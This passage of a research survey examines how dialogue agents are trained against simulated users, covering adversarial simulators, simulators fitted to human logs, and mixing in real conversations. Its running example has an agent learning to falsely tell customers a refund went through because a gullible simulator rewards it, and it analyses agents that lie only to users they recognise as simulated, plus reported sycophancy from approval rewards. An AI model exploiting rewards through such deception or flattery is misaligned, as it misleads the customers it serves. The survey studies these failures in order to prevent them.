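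Qwen2.5-72B simulated the user in training and GPT-4.1 did so in the tests, so the agent was tested with a simulator it had not seen. On noisy retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded 24.1% of the time before training, 31.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 36.4% after NoisyAgent training. On clean retail tasks, the figures were 35.3%, 46.5% and 47.6%. Ordinary training therefore added 7.7 percentage points on noisy tasks and 11.2 on clean ones, while NoisyAgent training added 12.3 on both. The noisy tests combine difficult users with faulty tools, so the gains on them cannot be attributed to training with difficult users alone.

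A further experiment, on food delivery tasks with the same agent, removed parts of the method:

| Training | Success on noisy tasks | Success on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Mixture, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Mixture, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

An agent trained only on noisy attempts did worse than one trained without noise, even on the noisy tasks. Mixing in clean attempts mattered much more than raising the difficulty gradually.

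Shim and colleagues and the NoisyAgent team chose the kinds of difficulty in advance instead of training the simulated user to defeat the agent. NoisyAgent adjusted only the amount of difficulty. Their results support training with difficult users but do not show that an adversary would choose better kinds of difficulty than a person can.

### Why old adversaries stay in the training set

When two learners train against each other, they can cycle through the same strategies without making progress. Suppose the simulated customer learns to give wrong order numbers, and the agent learns to double-check every number. The customer then becomes impatient, which punishes double-checking, so the agent stops checking and wrong order numbers work again. Each side keeps earning reward by beating the other's latest version, but the agent never learns to handle both customers. Liu and colleagues' booking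 agent showed similar forgetting when it trained with one fixed simulator after another.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by saving every version of the adversary, here an attacker who tries to mislead the agent. In each conversation, the agent faces a saved version picked at random, so it can no longer gain by forgetting an old tactic. The adversary trains only against the latest agent, because tactics that beat an older, weaker agent may no longer work. As saved versions accumulate, the agent faces each one less often. After 20 rounds, each appears in only 5% of conversations, including the newest, which is probably the most useful.

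Another approach trains several adversaries at once. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), agents trained with one adversary coped fairly well with random noise, but agents trained with a group were better at resisting a new adversary trained to defeat them. The method updates only the few adversaries that currently harm the agent most. When all of them were updated, agents did poorly, even against the most harmful adversary in their own training group.

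### The price for ordinary customers

Most customers are not trying to make the agent fail, and preparing for those who behave as if they were could make it worse for everyone else. Suppose a fraction w of real customers are difficult, and adversarial training raises success by b with them but lowers it by c with the rest. The training helps overall only if

w·b > (1 − w)·c

If 5% of customers are difficult, raising the success rate with them by 30 percentage points adds 1.5 points to the overall rate, but a 2-point drop with the other 95% subtracts 1.9.

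So far, experiments have found little sign of this loss when training includes enough ordinary conditions. Shim and colleagues' model improved slightly with cooperative users, and NoisyAgent beat ordinary training on clean tasks at both model sizes. In the experiment with two robot arms, the adversarially trained agent succeeded about 50% of the time against the trained adversary, compared with about 30% for the ordinary agent. It did almost as well as the ordinary agent when the other arm moved at random. The loss does appear when all the training is difficult, as in NoisyAgent's delivery tasks when every attempt included noise.

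Success rates can also miss problems that matter to customers. Chen, Cai and colleagues found that on clean retail tasks their agent wrote about twice as much as the ordinarily trained one, 3,923 tokens per conversation against 1,982. They interpret this as clearer and more explicit communication. Long replies don't make GPT-4.1 impatient, but a customer on a phone may lose patience with them, and the tests would not record this.

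Some supposedly difficult behaviour is also quite normal. Zhou and colleagues found that people send very short messages far more often than GPT-4o does, so an agent that learns to handle fragments is preparing for ordinary customers whom a cooperative simulator leaves out. The objection is stronger against searches such as StressSim, which look for the worst valid conversation, however rare. A developer could weight each difficult behaviour by how often it occurs in real conversations, but would first have to collect those conversations.

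None of these studies tested a trained agent with people. Shim and colleagues asked nine annotators which simulated users seemed more realistic, and Sharma and colleagues used people only to check the validity judge. The closest evidence from people is the live study in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, but that project selected personas that resembled people rather than ones that made the agent fail.

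## Simulators fitted to human conversations

An agent can exploit a simulated user only where the simulator reacts differently from people. Using varied and difficult simulators is meant to stop the agent from benefiting from those differences. Fitting the simulator to records of what people did is a more direct approach, meant to reduce the differences themselves.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) made an early case for fitting simulators to human behaviour, using the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers recorded people playing in pairs and trained a network to imitate their moves. They then trained one agent with this network as its partner and others by self-play. The agent trained with the human model did better with real people than the self-play agents did.

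In later work on the same game, Strouse and colleagues found that agents trained with varied partners played better with people than agents trained with an imitation of human players. Some knowledge of people is better than none, but a rough model of them can be less useful than well-chosen variety. The case for realism therefore depends on how accurate the fitted model is, and in which situations.

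### How the simulator's error limits the damage

Suppose the same rule scores conversations with the simulator and with people, and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Let h_t be everything said before the user's message at turn t, including the agent's latest reply. Let TV(h_t) be the total variation distance between the simulator's next message and a person's, which is the largest difference in probability that any set of possible messages can have under the two. A standard result then says

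|J_S(π) − J_H(π)| ≤ Σ_t E[ TV(h_t) ]

where the average is over conversations between agent π and people. If a conversation has five user turns and the distance averages 2% at each, the simulated score can be wrong by at most 0.10.

This limit holds for every exploit, including ones nobody has thought of. Persona lists and validity rules provide no such limit. In the refund example, the simulator and people differ only when the agent falsely claims success, which happens with probability p. The right-hand side is therefore at most p, and the actual gap is 0.8p.

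The average covers the situations that this particular agent creates, so the limit changes whenever training changes the agent.

### Predicting the user's next message

The main recipe reverses the usual training of an assistant. A developer takes real conversations between people and assistants and trains a language model to predict what the person wrote next. If u_t is the person's message at turn t and g is any description of their goal or background, the model's parameters φ minimise

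L(φ) = −Σ_t log p_φ(u_t | g, h_t)

The assistant's turns are only context. On average, this loss equals the natural unpredictability of people plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people to the simulator, so reducing it brings the simulator closer to people. The total variation distance between them is at most the square root of half that divergence. Guaranteeing a distance of 2% per turn this way would require a divergence of about 0.0008, which is hardly realistic for free text. There is therefore a mathematical reason why the method should help, but no guarantee that a particular simulator is close to people.

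Naous, Laban and colleagues used this approach in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) to build the UserLM simulators. They argue that assistant models make poor users because developers train them to give exhaustive, well-organised answers without ambiguity or grammatical errors, whereas people often put little effort into each message and refine their request as they go. When a UserLM simulator played the user in coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's performance as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

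A lower agent score doesn't prove that the simulator is more realistic, because a confused or broken simulator would also lower the score. Zhou and colleagues attributed their agent's low success with UserLM-8B and other specialised simulators to this kind of problem.

Naous and colleagues also report that better assistants make worse simulators, but newer results are mixed. *MIMESIS* reports that Claude Opus 5 matched real users' behaviour in 80.6% of comparisons on the RealUserSim benchmark and GPT-5.5 in 76.5%. The best of the earlier purpose-built simulators reached 71.3%, and the small assistant model Qwen3-8B reached 44.4%. Strong assistants can evidently imitate people quite well when given a detailed profile, but these match rates don't show how hard they make the agent's task.

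### Training a simulator to pass for a person

A simulator trained to predict the next message learns from real conversations, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier messages, so small oddities can build up. It may also fall back on the most common phrases. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a simulator for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Distinct words made up 49.9% of the user's words in real sessions, 43.0% with a simulator fine-tuned on 40,000 sessions, and 38.2% with one fine-tuned on 160,000, so more data had made the simulator more repetitive.

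A second method adds a discriminator, a model that classifies conversations as simulated or real, and trains the simulator to fool it. Researchers call this adversarial training, but the simulator's opponent is the discriminator rather than the agent, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds. A pleasant simulated customer who makes the agent's job easy scores well if real customers are often like that.

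In *Adversarial Learning of Neural User Simulators for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to training agents. They reported that agents trained with such a simulator succeeded more often on restaurant search than agents trained with one that only imitated recorded users.

DIAL brings the method to large language models. It starts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 160,000 real sessions, then repeats the following steps:

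1. The simulator holds conversations with the chatbot.
2. A new discriminator learns to separate these from real sessions. After each user message, it estimates the probability p_t that the user is real.
3. The program scores each simulated message by how far it moved that estimate.
4. At the two worst messages in a session, the simulator writes eight alternatives.
5. The program pairs a good alternative with a bad one, and further training makes the simulator more likely to write the good one.

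The score in step 3 is the change in log-odds:

r_t = ln[ p_t / (1 − p_t) ] − ln[ p_{t−1} / (1 − p_{t−1}) ]

A message that lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.5 scores −1.39. The program keeps a pair only if the better message scores above zero and the worse one scores below zero.

The simulator trains on a fixed set of pairs in each round because it could otherwise learn to exploit the discriminator, much as an agent exploits a simulator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. Their discriminator is a large language model that compares a real reply with a simulated one and rates from 1 to 7 how likely the simulated one is to be the human's. In early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the discriminator judged more likely to be human than the real ones, so the researchers capped the rating at 5.

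Even with the cap, human judges picked the simulated chat reply as the real one 57% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the simulator had apparently learned how readers expect people to sound, which differs slightly from how people actually sound. On Reddit comments, the simulator scored 50%, up from 41% with fine-tuning alone.

### What three rounds achieved

DIAL's simulator became much harder to detect. After ten turns, the correlation between the discriminator's verdicts and the truth was 0.80 for the fine-tuned simulator and 0.34 after three rounds. People who saw a real and a simulated session side by side picked the real one 67% of the time at first and 55% at the end; guessing would give 50%. Each of these figures comes from 100 pairs.

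The more useful test concerns the chatbot. The team took 14 versions of it and used GPT-5 to flag faulty replies in simulated and real conversations. They then correlated the two failure rates across versions:

| Simulated user | Correlation with real failure rates | Mismatch in kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama 70B | 0.629 | 0.542 |
| Fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions | 0.528 | 0.671 |
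| After round one | 0.685 | 0.630 |
| After round two | 0.818 | 0.318 |
| After round three | 0.781 | 0.148 |

(The last column is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so lower is better.)

Fine-tuning alone brought the overall failure rate close to the real one, while untuned models made the chatbot look much safer than it was. But the fine-tuned simulator did slightly worse than its untuned base model on both measures in the table, and results improved once the discriminator was added. These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 14 chatbots. The 95% interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.94 for the highest correlation and 0.00 to 0.83 for the fine-tuned simulator.

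Six of the paper's eight authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the human judges were members of the team. The judges were probably harder to fool than strangers would be because they knew the simulators' quirks. An outside replication would still be stronger evidence, but it would be difficult because the real sessions are private. The project also trained no agents with its simulator, so it shows that realistic users help to find failures but doesn't test whether they help to prevent them.

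A discriminator's low score is weak evidence that a simulator is realistic. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, point out that a discriminator that guesses at random makes every simulator look perfect. They recommend first checking the discriminator on cases where the right score is known to be 50% or 100%.

If a discriminator is right with probability a on an equal mixture of real and simulated conversations, the total variation distance between them is at least 2a − 1, with equality only for the best possible discriminator. A correlation of 0.34 corresponds to about 67% accuracy, so DIAL's final conversations were still at least about a third away from real ones by this measure after ten turns. A discriminator can therefore prove that a simulator is unrealistic, but its failure to tell simulated conversations from real ones is only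 weak evidence that the simulator is realistic. Any difference it does detect may be harmless, such as punctuation, or may be a reaction that an agent could exploit.

### MIMESIS, from human messages to a trained agent

Researchers at Meta and two universities extended the approach to agent training in *MIMESIS*, published in October 2026. They trained simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three stages.

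The first stage of training was next-message prediction on 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. The second used 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. From these, the simulator learned to write a private thought before each public message. This repaired damage from the first stage, which had taught the model to answer without thinking. On one test of predicting people's mistakes, the original model scored 60.7 and wrote a median of 540 words before answering. After training on messages alone, it scored 25.7 and wrote 56 words. The finished simulator, also trained on the reported thoughts, scored 63.0 and wrote 583 words.

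The third stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks at once. One of them trained 13 awkward behaviours that the team had found in the annotated conversations, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never stated, adding requirements late, or not answering a clarifying question. The simulator played customers in support scenarios, and a language model scored each conversation:

r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

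Here, e is whether the behaviour occurred, p whether it came at a suitable moment, n how natural it was and c whether it fitted the facts of the case. The program halved the reward if the simulator announced the behaviour ("as a frustrated customer, I will now...") instead of acting it out. The 9-billion-parameter model made such announcements in 41% of its first attempts. A third of the scenarios called for no awkward behaviour, so that the simulator wouldn't become difficult in every conversation.

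The team then measured how a fixed GPT-5.5 agent's success rate on τ-bench varied with the simulated customer. *MIMESIS* reports that the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading general-purpose models. With two small, untuned Qwen models, its success rate was 14.9 and 16.0 points lower than with people. With each of the purpose-built simulators, it was within 10.3 points of the human figure. When tasks were grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rates with the 9-billion-parameter simulator differed from those with people by 6.9 points on average, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 played the customer.

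The human figure may come from an older agent. Zhou and colleagues also reported 63.6% with people on τ-bench, but they used GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused those conversations, part of the gap of about 20 points comes from a better agent, not from easier users, and a simulator that brings GPT-5.5 down to 63.6% would be somewhat harder than real customers.

In one of the paper's examples, the script describes such a customer, a private person who is reluctant to share information and wants a cheaper lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. The larger MIMESIS simulator kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer.

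For the agent experiment, the team froze the simulator and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent with it for 100 steps of GRPO. A second agent trained in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user. Training covered five environments, including travel planning and τ-bench tasks, and testing added three new ones. Nine simulators that neither agent had met played the users in the tests. The average scores were:

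| Agent | Average score with nine unseen simulators |
|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 |
| Trained with GPT-5.5 | 26.10 |
| Trained with MIMESIS | 29.54 |
| Trained with MIMESIS, plus coaching | 31.09 |

Changing the simulator increased the gain from training by about 45%. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine models, by between 1.46 points (Claude Opus 5) and 4.55 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The coaching in the last row uses the simulator's private thoughts. Another model turns each thought and the reply that followed into a short note on what the agent could have done better. Training then gives more weight to the words to which a copy of the agent assigns a higher probability when given the note.

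The averages do not show how widely the results differ between environments. In FunctionGym, the average score across the nine simulators was 6.3 after training with GPT-5.5 and 20.5 after training with MIMESIS. On the τ-bench tasks, which are the closest to customer service, the two scores were 14.1 and 15.6, and the agent trained with MIMESIS was ahead with only five of the nine simulators. The reported averages are not plain means of the eight environments' scores. MIMESIS also does better when the methods are ranked within each environment, which avoids combining different scales.

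The trained agents did well with all nine test simulators, which is encouraging because four were models trained to simulate people and the other five were general assistants. But an agent could satisfy all nine and still annoy a real customer, and no people tested these agents. Suh and colleagues' trial is better evidence of how trained agents perform with people.

### When realistic users are easy to fool

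More realistic simulators can also overlook an assistant's mistakes, as real users do, which advocates of realism rarely stress. In another example from *MIMESIS*, an assistant tells someone learning English that it has added missing commas, but its corrected sentences don't contain them. The real user and the MIMESIS simulator both thanked the assistant and moved on, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing the same user, all pointed out the mistake.

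MIMESIS made the better prediction. But if the reward is the user's approval, an agent trained with MIMESIS may learn that false explanations do not lower its reward, whereas the less realistic simulators would have penalised them. This behaviour works equally well on people, so it is not simulator exploitation, and the remedy has to be a reward that depends on whether the explanation was true.

### The logs record reactions to the old agent

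The most serious objection to fitted simulators is that training leads the new agent into situations the logs hardly contain. The simulator learns how people reacted to the assistant that produced its data. As training moves the new agent away from that assistant's behaviour, the agent gives replies that the simulator has had little chance to learn how people react to.

In the refund example, suppose the old agent falsely claimed success in one conversation in 1,000. If the simulated customer always believes this claim and real customers never do, the simulator is wrong in only 0.1% of the logged conversations. It would pass almost any test of realism, and its estimate of the old agent's reward would be off by 0.0008. But the false claim earns 1.0 with this simulator and honesty earns 0.6, so training raises the claim's frequency to 100%. The same simulator is then wrong in every conversation,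 and the error in its reward estimate grows to 0.8.

A discriminator doesn't help much, because it compares simulated sessions with real ones from the same logs. DIAL updates the simulator and the discriminator over repeated rounds, but the real sessions stay the same.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *UserLM-R1* that fine-tuning also limits how well a simulator generalises beyond its training data. They tested simulated users on 220 cases covering 11 kinds of manipulation by the agent, such as false urgency. On their measure of vulnerability, where lower is better, the assistant model Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 when it answered directly and 31.4 when it reasoned first. Their own simulator of the same size scored 14.1.

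That simulator scored low partly because it was rewarded for spotting traps and counterattacking. Real customers fall for false urgency, so a simulator with these habits may be too suspicious rather than too trusting. This is probably the safer error for preventing manipulation. But an agent that needs to reassure nervous customers about a real deadline might learn the wrong behaviour from it.

The language models used as fitted simulators don't learn only from the logs. They have also been trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to being misled, and may apply it to a reply that no logged assistant gave. Logs from many assistants can also help, since a reply that is rare for one may be common for another. MIMESIS drew on 62 collections. DIAL's result across 14 chatbots suggests that a fitted simulator can cope with some variation in the agent, but those chatbots were versions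 of one product, and none had been optimised against the simulator.

### Refitting the simulator as the agent changes

Collecting new data as the agent changes is more reliable. The developer trains the agent for a while, lets it talk to some real people, adds those conversations to the logs, refits the simulator and resumes training.

In the refund example, suppose the developer pauses training when the agent makes the false claim in 10% of conversations. A thousand new conversations with people then contain about 100 reactions to the claim, while a thousand old logs contain about one. The refitted simulator predicts that customers won't accept the claim, so the reward for making it drops from 1.0 to 0.2 and further training removes it. Keeping the old conversations in the data also matters, because without them the simulator may no longer predict how people respond to behaviour that the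 agent has stopped showing.

Refits are hard to time because an exploit can spread through a policy in a few updates, and long gaps between refits let the agent move far from the latest data. A penalty for departing from the last version that talked with people would slow this drift, but it would also slow useful changes. MIMESIS used neither safeguard, since it kept its simulator frozen and switched this kind of penalty off. Its 100 training steps may have been too few for serious exploitation, but its tests did not include people, so there is no way to tell.

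Refitting also exposes customers to the behaviour that the developer wants to remove. About 100 of them would be told that a refund had gone through when it hadn't. With a mental-health chatbot, even a handful of such conversations could be unacceptable, and paid volunteers, who have less at stake, may not react as patients would. Once a developer has collected conversations between people and the latest agent, the agent could also learn from those conversations directly, without a simulator.

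## Mixing real human conversations into training

Real customers can expose errors that every simulator in an ensemble shares, because those errors are about how real customers react. The drawback is that each trial conversation requires a user's participation, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out.

Developers can use real conversations in four ways. They can let the agent talk with people during training and learn from the outcome. They can take logged conversations as fixed examples, in which the agent writes a new reply at some point in the log and receives a score for it. They can give a simulator a real person's opening message and let it continue from there. Or they can use real conversations to correct the simulator between rounds of training. The main difference lies in who reacts when the agent tries something new:

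| Use of real conversations | Who reacts to the agent's new reply | Reward for the false refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Live training conversations | A person | 0.2 |
| Logs as fixed examples | Nobody | Whatever the scorer gives it |
| Real opening, simulated continuation | The simulator | 1.0 |
| Correcting the simulator | The refitted simulator | Falls from 1.0 towards 0.2 once the data include the claim |

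Starting simulated conversations with real users' opening messages corrects what the simulator asks for and how it first phrases the request, but not how it reacts to the refund claim at the end of the conversation.

### How much of the training has to be real

Suppose that a share a of the training conversations is live and the rest use the gullible simulator. The false claim then earns

(1 − a) × 1.0 + a × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8a

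Honesty earns 0.6 with everyone, so it earns more than the claim only if a, the share of real conversations, exceeds one half. With 10% real conversations, the claim still earns 0.92. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* trained an agent on mathematics problems in only ten updates, but each used a batch of 8,192 samples. Making half of those samples real would take about 41,000 conversations with people.

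A developer can give each real conversation more weight. If it counts w times as much as a simulated one, honest behaviour earns more reward than the exploit when a, the share of real conversations, exceeds 1/(1 + w). With a weight of nine, the share only has to exceed 10%. But one unusual customer then also has nine times as much influence on the policy. As with refitting a simulator, the real conversations must also contain the exploit.

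A larger penalty for lying to real people may not reduce the share of real conversations needed, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If lying to a person earned −1 instead of 0.2, the average reward would favour honesty once the share a of real conversations passed 20%. But in a group of eight conversations with people, a single lie among seven honest replies gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether it lowers the reward by 0.4 or 1.6. If the other groups consist entirely of simulated conversations, the threshold stays at one half.

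Groups of attempts at the same task are hard to collect from real customers, because a customer has one errand and will not go through it eight times. The developer has to either pay people to act out the same task repeatedly or use a training method that doesn't compare attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot tell real conversations from simulated ones. If it can always tell them apart, the policy that earns the most reward is to be honest with people and lie to the simulator, whatever the value of a. That policy treats customers well, but the agent then learns nothing useful about refunds from the simulated conversations.

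Imperfect recognition is more likely, and it helps customers when real conversations are scarce but hurts them when they are plentiful. Suppose that 90% of simulated users and 20% of real customers write tidy, complete sentences. With 30% real conversations, only about 9% of the tidy writers in training are real customers, so the agent learns to lie to tidy writers and be honest with the others. It then lies to one real customer in five, whereas an agent that could not tell users apart would lie to everyone. With 60% real conversations, real customers still make up only a quarter of the tidy writers, so the agent still lies to tidy writers, whereas an agent that could not tell users apart would be honest with everyone.

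### Deep Dyna-Q and its successors

Researchers were working on this trade-off before large language models played the user. Peng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Dyna-Q*, trained an agent to book cinema tickets. The agent was a small network that chose among dialogue acts, such as asking for the date. The simulator, which they called a world model, was another small network. From the state of the conversation and the agent's last act, it predicted the user's next act, the reward and whether the conversation would end. Both networks started from 280 recorded human conversations, and training then repeated three steps:

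1. The agent has one conversation with a real user and learns from it.
2. The program trains the world model further on the stored real conversations.
3. The agent has K conversations with the world model and learns from those.

With K = 10, about 9% of the conversations are real, far below the threshold of one half. The method can still work because step 2 also refits the simulator, which should eventually make the simulated conversations discourage a false claim too.

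In the experiment with people, volunteers received a booking to make and reported afterwards whether the agent had managed it. Success rates were:

| Simulated conversations per real one | After 100 real conversations | After 150 real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 46.2% | 56.4% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 64.2% |

Each figure averages only two training runs. (The paper also gives 73.3% for the last agent and 45.5% for the first after 200 rounds, although it describes runs of 150 conversations.)

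Peng and colleagues tested the value of step 2 at lower cost by using a rule-based simulator in place of people. After 300 rounds, the agent succeeded 64.8% of the time with no world model, 64.1% with one frozen at the start, and 78.4% with one that was corrected during training and supplied ten simulated conversations per "real" one. An agent with ten times as many "real" conversations reached 83.6%. By the end, the frozen world model had added nothing, while the corrected one had closed nearly three quarters of the gap to that agent's result.

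Even a regularly corrected world model did harm late in training, when the agent was already better than simulated conversations could make it. Peng and colleagues therefore reduced K at that stage. Later projects tried to automate this decision.

*Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2018) used a discriminator to filter simulated conversations. The agent learns from a conversation only if the discriminator estimates the probability that it is real at between 0.45 and 0.55. After 100 rounds, this agent did significantly better with people than agents trained without the filter or without a world model. Its lead in simulation was also largest then, at 74.7% against 54.7% without the filter and 44.7% without a world model. By round 300 it had fallen behind both, at 72.0% against 80.7% and 78.7% respectively. Each figure is based on 150 test conversations, so the later differences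 could be chance.

In the same experiments, when the simulator was a world model that never changed and supplied nine conversations for every "real" one, the success rate fell from 34.7% after 100 rounds to 24.0% after 200 and zero after 300.

*Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2018) dropped the fixed ratio. After each real conversation, the agent practises with the world model until a classifier's rating of the simulated conversations falls below a threshold, then returns to a person. The world model also picks booking requests that the agent often fails or has rarely practised. In simulation, this agent reached 85.3% after 200 rounds, while one with a fixed ratio of four to one reached 77.3%. An agent with a ratio of nine to one and no quality control fell from 68.0% after 100 rounds to 37.3% after 300. But by round 300, the switching agent's 78.0% was hardly better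 than the 76.7% of an agent with no simulator, so the main benefit was faster learning. People who tried three of the agents after 150 rounds also did best with the switching one.

*Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) treats human time as a fixed budget. For each booking request, the agent first practises with the world model. If it succeeds at least two thirds of the time, the program uses only those simulated conversations for training. If it succeeds a third of the time or less, two people act out the conversation, one playing the agent, so that the agent can learn from a demonstration. If its success rate is between those thresholds, one person talks with the agent. With people in the training loop, the success rate after 100 rounds was 75.4%, compared with 42.0% for the original Deep Dyna-Q.

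This rule saves human effort but is bad at catching exploits. If the world model accepts an agent's lies, the agent appears to succeed every time, so the program never calls a person to check. Human conversations go to tasks where the agent is already known to fail, instead of those where it seems to do well and exploitation occurs. A developer worried about exploits should reserve some human conversations for the tasks with the highest simulated scores.

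Research on Deep Dyna-Q continued at least until *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q* (2024), but its figures are weak evidence about current agents, which write free text and use software tools. Retraining after every conversation also takes far more compute with a large language model than with a small network. The lasting result is that a little real data helped much more when it was also used to correct the simulator.

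### Why fixed logs mislead a changed agent

Logged conversations are cheaper than live ones, and companies with a running product already have them. But a log continues the same way whatever the new agent writes. Suppose that in a log the old agent admitted that a refund had failed, and the customer asked for a supervisor. If the new agent instead says the refund went through, the next message is still the request for a supervisor. The log therefore doesn't show the agent how a customer would react to that claim, or give it practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

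*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* puts a limit on the effect. Let ε_i be the average difference between the new and old agents' choices at turn i of the logged conversations, counting from zero and adding up the absolute differences in probability. If a conversation has H turns and the reward at each is at most R in size, the total rewards of the two agents differ by at most

R Σ_i (H − i) ε_i

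Early differences matter most because they affect every later turn. If ε is the same at every turn, the limit is R·ε·H(H + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the conversation's length, H. The same formula applies to a simulator's errors if ε is replaced by the difference between simulated and real users.

The paper's conclusion that errors compound quadratically is too strong. The formula is an upper limit, and it is quadratic only because it adds up a reward from every turn. The paper's experiments give a single reward at the end, and in that case the limit grows in proportion to the conversation's length.

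In those experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to help a user with mathematics problems and document editing. One version trained on fixed logs. Another trained with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to act as the user, and a third with the same Qwen model after fine-tuning on recorded conversations. The editing score is BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of the final document matches a reference text:

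| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Fixed logs | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Prompted simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

The paper claims that interactive training consistently beats training on fixed logs, but in the editing task, training with the prompted simulator left the agent worse than no training, and the agent's conversations grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. Fixed logs may contain no reaction to the agent's new replies, but training on them cannot reward the agent for pleasing a bad simulator. The fine-tuned simulator did best on both tasks, though its leads over the prompted simulator in mathematics and over fixed logs in editing are within the variation between repeated runs.

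According to the paper's appendix, the user in the fine-tuning conversations was a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, although the paper describes the data as human interactions. The same model played the user in the tests and judged the mathematics answers, so no people took part at any stage. The results therefore show that an agent does better with a particular user if its training simulator has learned from that user's conversations. This is still useful evidence for correcting simulators with real data, but a language model is probably much easier to imitate than a population of customers.

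In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used WildChat, a dataset of over a million conversations between real people and ChatGPT. They found that in 26.5% of user messages, the user tried an earlier request again and told the assistant what to change. Their method has the model rewrite its earlier reply to follow such a message, then trains it to prefer the rewrite. A separate reward model discards rewrites it rates below the original. This avoids part of the problem with simulated users, because the feedback comes from a real person who read the reply.

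However, the users had complained about ChatGPT's replies, which the team did not want to train on. The team replaced those replies with new ones that a Llama model wrote to fit the surrounding messages, so a user may ask for more detail after a reply that already had plenty. The trained models still followed instructions and adapted to individual users better than the comparison models did, and a study with people suggested the same. Average accuracy on reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the training feedback for reasoning came from simulated users who pointed out errors.

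### People can be exploited too

Real conversations correct a simulator's errors about what people do, but they don't show whether people are right to approve of an agent's responses. An agent trained for approval can learn to exploit human weaknesses instead of a simulator's.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) documented this on a large scale at Meta, using the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team trained a reward model on a million logged replies to predict the probability of a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. By the standards applied to simulators, it predicted human behaviour extremely well.

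They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the high weight by 28%, so the gain carried over to real people. But the helpfulness score fell further as the weight rose, and the safety score fell with both weights. With too much weight on hearts, the model also learned to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when a conversation closes warmly. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom like them.

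The best-known case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Because the trial measured users' approval, it could not have revealed the problem.

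Misplaced approval also changes the mixing calculation. The false refund claim earned 0.2 with real customers because they checked their bank accounts. If the reward is a rating at the end of the chat, many of them will not have checked yet. Suppose that only a fraction v of real customers check before they rate the agent. The claim then earns

1 − 0.8av

and honesty wins only if the product av exceeds one half. If 40% check in time, lying earns 0.68 even when every training conversation is with a real person.

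The developer can ask for the rating a week later, which raises v, or take the reward from the refund record. With the record, a false claim scores badly even if a gullible simulated customer believes it. But developers have no such record for many chatbot requests, such as advice about a decision or comfort after a bad day, where the user's approval may be the only signal available.

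## Whether success with an unseen simulator predicts success with people

The most direct way to find out whether an agent has learned to exploit its simulated user is to let people use it. Most projects instead test the agent with a held-out simulator, one not used in training. *LOGIGEN* did this with GPT-4.1, MUST with three simulators, and *MIMESIS* with nine.

If an agent's gain disappears with a held-out simulator, the gain probably depended on behaviour specific to the training simulator. A gain that remains may still not carry over to people, since they may behave differently from both simulators. Only a few studies have tested the same agents with both held-out simulators and people.

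### A grid of training and test simulators

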